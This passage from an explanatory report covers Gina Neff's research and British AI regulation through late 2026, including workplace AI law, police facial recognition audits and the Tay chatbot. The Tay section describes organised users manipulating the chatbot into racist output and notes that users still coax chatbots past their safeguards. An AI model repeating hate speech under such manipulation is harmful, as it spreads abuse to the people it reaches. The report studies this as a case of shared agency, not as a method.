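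Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect a worker's legal rights or have a similarly serious effect. A decision counts even if AI only supported it, so an employer could not escape the law by having a manager sign off the software's recommendation. The main provisions in Allen and Masters are these:

- Before using such a system, the employer must assess its risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights, and must repeat the assessment at least once a year.
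- The employer must consult staff directly, and must consult trade unions at least a month before the system starts and every 12 months after that.
- Workers and jobseekers can demand a personal explanation of a decision that harms them and ask a human to reconsider it.
- Employers may not use emotion recognition, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as faces, in high-risk decisions that could harm a worker.
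- In a discrimination case, the employer must prove that the system did not discriminate. An employer that did not build or modify the system has a defence if it audited it thoroughly beforehand.
- Dismissing an employee through unfair reliance on such a system is automatically unfair.

Suppose a delivery firm's software recommends dismissing a driver for slow rounds. Under the bill, the firm would already have assessed the software and discussed it with staff. The driver could ask how the system had judged the rounds, have a person review the case, and take the firm to an employment tribunal.

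The bill would give workers some of the voice in Neff's definition of democracy through consultation, but employers could still install the software over their objections. This falls short of the "equally effective voice" that Bowles and Gintis wanted.

The law firm Linklaters noted in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* that the draft had no government backing when it appeared. Ministers have since consulted on one part of the subject, workplace monitoring, and the TUC responded in *Make Work Pay*. The main demand is still unmet. *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) reported that Welsh trade unions were again asking for a say before employers introduce AI. Their report drew on a workshop with 20 union representatives, so it shows that the complaint persists but not how common it is.

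In a 2023 letter to The Times, Neff asked for independent researchers to have access to the platforms' data. Parliament took a step towards this with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers who study online safety. The power does not help researchers until a minister makes such regulations.

Neff is deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a state-funded programme that supports research, innovation and skills. In 2023 she described it as an open network of researchers from many disciplines and all four nations of the UK, and said she led its strategy group. After the programme held consultations around the country, she warned that discussions of responsible AI could leave out the concerns of regional economies. She raised the same worry about the government's growth plan in her 2025 essay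 by asking "where?". National productivity could rise while most of the gains went to a few cities. In her April 2025 article she asked for innovation that supports local communities and for approaches to governance "beyond the 'growth' narrative".

The Oxford Internet Institute, where Neff had been a professor, convened the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance to advise governments on using AI in public services. The commission's final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021), recommended new independent standards bodies to bring government, industry and civil society together. Neff has since asked for something similar, but there is no firm evidence that she held a formal role in the commission or helped write its recommendations.

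### British law at the end of 2026

Britain still has no general AI law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains that data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety laws each cover some uses of AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called this arrangement "patchy and confused". Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and systems that profiled prisoners in ways that affected ethnic minorities most. The committee found that developers could too easily pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their products. It asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

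Narayan was not persuaded. Breese reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan also claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this was an overstatement, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law does not forbid training itself.

In November Neff and nine other signatories wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for a bill based on human rights. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) contains five demands:

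- binding duties on everyone involved in developing and using AI;
- a ban on systems that are incompatible with human rights;
- an independent oversight body with enough power and money;
- ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI;
- no exemptions that would weaken these protections.

This goes further than Neff's 2023 call to strengthen existing regulators. In its 20 November reply to the human rights committee, the government emphasised the role of those regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

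Frontier AI has no dedicated law either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the AI Security Institute, the renamed body set up after Bletchley Park, depends on AI companies' cooperation. The government has no statutory right to examine a model before release, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. Three years after the summit, ministers had passed no law on either present harms or frontier risk, so legislation on one had not displaced legislation on the other.

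The government was moving faster on frontier risk, though. In October it proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement that humans must stay in control of AI. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027.

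Burnham's language was close to Neff's. AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", he said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But he also told MPs that his intervention came partly from conversations with the leading laboratories, according to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained in the same session that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. The government now has its own experts at the AI Security Institute, which it lacked when Sunak spoke in 2023, but it still learns a good deal about the most advanced models from the firms that build them.

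Asked about an AI bill, Burnham said common international principles should come first. As of 2 December, the government had set no timetable for a bill, Business Quarter reported. The G20 leaders are due to meet in November 2027. If the government waited for that meeting, a bill would arrive at least four years after Neff called for "meaningful legislation" in her summit diary.

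## What her studies found about AI in use

On 27 October 2022, a year before the Bletchley Park summit, Neff's research centre published a *sociotechnical audit* of police use of facial recognition, a present harm that British politicians were already debating. Such an audit checks a deployed system against legal, technical and organisational standards together. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow, wrote the report under Neff's supervision. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit and Neff, 2023) presented the method at a conference on fairness in computing.

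### The audit of police facial recognition

In *live facial recognition*, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist in real time. The software scores how similar two faces are and alerts officers when the score passes a threshold. An officer then decides whether to stop the person.

Radiya-Dixit built her scorecard from British legislation, court rulings and recommendations from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. More than 30 people and organisations commented on it, including some from the police, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), a transcript of the launch. The questions fall into four sections:

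- whether the police can show that they comply with human rights, data protection and equality law;
- how reliable the software is, including for people of different ethnic groups;
- how officers review its results, what training they have, and who answers for any harm;
- whether independent experts, campaign groups and the communities most affected oversee its use.

She applied the scorecard to three deployments. South Wales Police tried live facial recognition between 2017 and 2019, and London's Metropolitan Police between 2016 and 2019. In the third, from December 2021 to March 2022, South Wales officers used a phone app to photograph people they had stopped and compare the photos with a watchlist.

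All three deployments failed to meet what the researchers called "minimum ethical and legal standards". The researchers set these standards themselves, as Tech Monitor explained, so a force could fail without breaking the law.

Equality law requires the police to consider how their actions affect different groups. To meet the audit's standard on bias, they also had to publish the evidence. The Met had evaluated its system for racial and gender bias but had not published the results or demographic data on the resulting arrests. Radiya-Dixit therefore found that it had not evaluated discrimination transparently. This finding concerns disclosure and does not show whether the system was fair.

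The research also found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, and that its watchlist included people who had been arrested but not convicted. The ethics body overseeing its trials had no independent expert in human rights or data protection, and the force did not consult the public beforehand.

These are serious failures of accountability, but an audit of three early trials cannot show how often British police forces fail. The Court of Appeal had already ruled the first South Wales trial unlawful in 2020, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for bias, so the audit's verdict on that trial was no surprise. Tech Monitor reported that Neff said all current police uses of live facial recognition had failed, but the audit's two live trials had ended three years earlier. A minister also could not use the audit to decide whether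 police cameras or future AI models should get more of a safety budget.

### Whether the findings justify a ban

The researchers supported a ban on police use of facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022). Neff was blunter about this than she would later be about the summit. Her advice to the police was "Don't do it," and she told Tech Monitor that the risks were far greater than "any small benefit" and that nobody had shown the deployments to be effective or safe.

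The Met replied that it had a firm legal basis in common law policing powers, which the Court of Appeal had recognised. It credited the technology with arrests for grievous bodily harm and drug offences, among others. The Met was right about its powers, but the court recognised them in the same case in which it ruled against South Wales Police. The Met's reply, as Tech Monitor reported it, did not address the unpublished bias results or redress for people the system misidentified.

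At the launch, an audience member asked what kind of use would pass. Radiya-Dixit thought a use could pass but doubted that current ones came close. Fraser Sampson, then the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, had welcomed the audit as a practical tool. He said some use had to be able to pass, or the standards would be "a list of ideals we know are unattainable". Nour Haider of the campaign group Privacy International, by contrast, took the long list of questions as a reason for police to stop scanning crowds and use the technology only in restricted settings, such as comparing one face with another in a police station.

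A force could meet some of the standards by publishing a bias test or appointing a human rights lawyer to its ethics committee. Failure to meet these standards justifies a halt until the force has fixed the problem. A permanent ban needs the further argument that scanning a crowd is too intrusive even when officers follow every rule. Haider made that argument when she compared such scanning to continuous stop and search. The audit did not weigh the intrusion against the crimes that facial recognition might solve, so it cannot support Neff's statement that the benefit is small.

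Neff was willing to deal with the police. On 25 October 2023, the day of her Royal Society panel, she went to an event on live facial recognition with the Metropolitan Police at the Alan Turing Institute. At the event, her colleague Ann Kristin Glenster presented a forthcoming framework for regulating police use of new technologies.

### Accuracy tests and wider use

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the software, NEC's NeoFace V4, in April 2023. Dadge notes in *Facial recognition policing* that both forces used it. South Wales Police decided to resume live deployments after the test. ITV News reported in *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) that the test had found "no risk of bias".

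The facial recognition software can be fair at one threshold and unfair at another. A lower threshold makes it recognise more people on the watchlist but also raises more false alarms. The Met had set the threshold at 0.55 in its ten trials. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy concluded from the laboratory's findings that this setting would have given worse results for Black people than for white people. The laboratory's test gave the Met a way to choose a better threshold, several years after it had begun scanning crowds.

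Essex Police, which uses software from a different company, Corsight, paused its cameras over possible bias and then commissioned further academic work. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* in March 2026, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's current threshold and very rarely picked out the wrong person. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. The burden therefore falls on people who really are on the list, with a wanted Black man more likely to be caught than a wanted white man. The force said it had revised its procedures and was confident enough to start again, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reported.

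Meanwhile, live facial recognition has spread to at least 13 police forces, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The Met recorded 962 arrests using the technology between September 2024 and September 2025, a figure ministers cite at the front of the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports on a pilot in Croydon, south London, where the Met used fixed cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. Police made 173 arrests, and overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are evidence that the cameras help police find suspects, which is more than Neff, in 2022, thought anyone had shown. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office compares Croydon only with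 its own past and crime may have fallen for other reasons.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The software had correctly identified the other 79, but officers did not arrest them. A more accurate algorithm would not settle whether those stops were proportionate, because that depends on who belongs on a watchlist.

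### The law in late 2026

No single law governs facial recognition yet. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objected in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police use had spread without specific legislation. General law still applies. When the ICO (2025) announced an audit of the South Wales and Gwent police forces, it insisted that facial recognition "does not operate in a legal vacuum", since data protection law requires any use of people's faces to be lawful, fair and proportionate.

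On 4 November 2026 the government accepted that the existing rules were a "vast patchwork" and promised a dedicated law. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed the details he still wanted. The table compares the four groups of failings from 2022 with the plan.

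| Failing in the 2022 audit | Government plan, November 2026 | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: deployments may have breached human rights law | A law requiring use to be proportionate and based on intelligence | How to measure necessity and proportionality |
| Discrimination: no transparent evaluation | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Who decides whether a system is acceptable |
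| Accountability: no clear redress | A legal code of practice, with court injunctions in extreme cases | What a person can claim after a wrongful stop |
| Oversight: no regular independent scrutiny | A new watchdog | Its powers, budget and expertise |

The plan addresses much of the criticism in the audit, but ministers have rejected the audit's main recommendation and are spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The audit's influence is hard to establish because ministers attribute the new safeguards to their public consultation, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also cites a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

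### Microsoft's chatbot Tay

Neff's best-known study of a chatbot is about Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Microsoft designed it to learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them, including organised users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan, got it to repeat racist slogans, and it was soon praising Hitler and insulting a game designer who campaigned against harassment. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. The company's head of research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack.

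In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied how people explained the behavior of the chatbot Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about its actions and personality, each from a different user, posted in the two weeks after its release. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and then compared their separate interpretations.

One group of users saw Tay as a victim. They thought it was an innocent machine that had reflected Twitter, and that people were to blame. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy found both accounts unsatisfying, because the first treats the technology as neutral until bad users corrupt it and the second leaves people with hardly any control.

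Neff and Nagy instead propose *symbiotic agency*, which extends the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of "proxy agency" to machines. Proxy agency means getting things done through other people, as when someone hires a lawyer. Users acted through Tay when they made it say things, and Tay's design shaped what they could make it say, so its tweets came from both the users and the design. People's beliefs about the bot also mattered. Microsoft had intended it as entertainment, while many users saw it as an objective picture of humanity or a system to break.

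To support this, Neff and Nagy compare Tay with XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which was built on similar technology and had 20 million registered users but no such collapse. This suggests that the code alone did not cause Tay's behaviour. But the two bots worked in different languages and on different platforms, and Neff and Nagy knew XiaoIce mainly from press reports and its developers' claims, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

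The study shows how some Twitter users made sense of Tay. It did not measure how common each view was or try to explain Tay's inner workings. Saying that agency was shared also does not settle how a regulator should divide the blame. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé later addressed responsibility directly in *Tay is you* (2019). Unlike Tay, today's leading chatbots acquire most of their behaviour in training before release, and one user's conversation does not normally change the model for everyone else. But Neff and Nagy's account still fits the way users coax these systems past their safeguards.

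### Work and data science

*AI@Work* (2020), which Neff wrote with Maggie McGrath and Nayana Prakash, reviewed news reports and academic studies of AI in workplaces. They grouped the problems into three types: integration, when a tool does not suit the workplace; reliance, when people trust it too much or too little; and transparency, when employers and workers cannot see how much human labour the system needs. Journalists tend to report conspicuous failures, so the review is better at identifying problems than at showing how common they are. Over-reliance, at least, was still a problem in 2026, when Parliament's human rights committee described disciplinary software that does most damage where managers rely on it too heavily.

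Neff also wrote *The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women* (2022), published by UNESCO, with Clementine Collett and Livia Gouvea Gomes. The report reviews existing research on several stages of working life, including recruitment, monitoring and training. A recruitment program that learns from a firm's past hiring can repeat the firm's preference for men, and a woman it rejects cannot benefit from fair monitoring or training there later.

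Both reviews came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They describe ways AI can harm workers, but they are poor guides to how many office jobs language models will create or destroy.

The textbook *Human-Centered Data Science* (2022), by Aragon, Guha, Kogan, Muller and Neff, advises practitioners to treat the choice of data and categories as a human decision that can introduce bias, and to combine statistics with methods such as interviews. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments so that it can double-book their slots. An analyst could train a model on attendance records and stop once it predicted well. One who followed the book would also talk to patients and receptionists, and might learn that many absentees depended on an unreliable bus. Double-booking their slots, even with an accurate model, would then put the people who already had the most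 trouble getting there into the most crowded clinics, when a later appointment would have helped them more.
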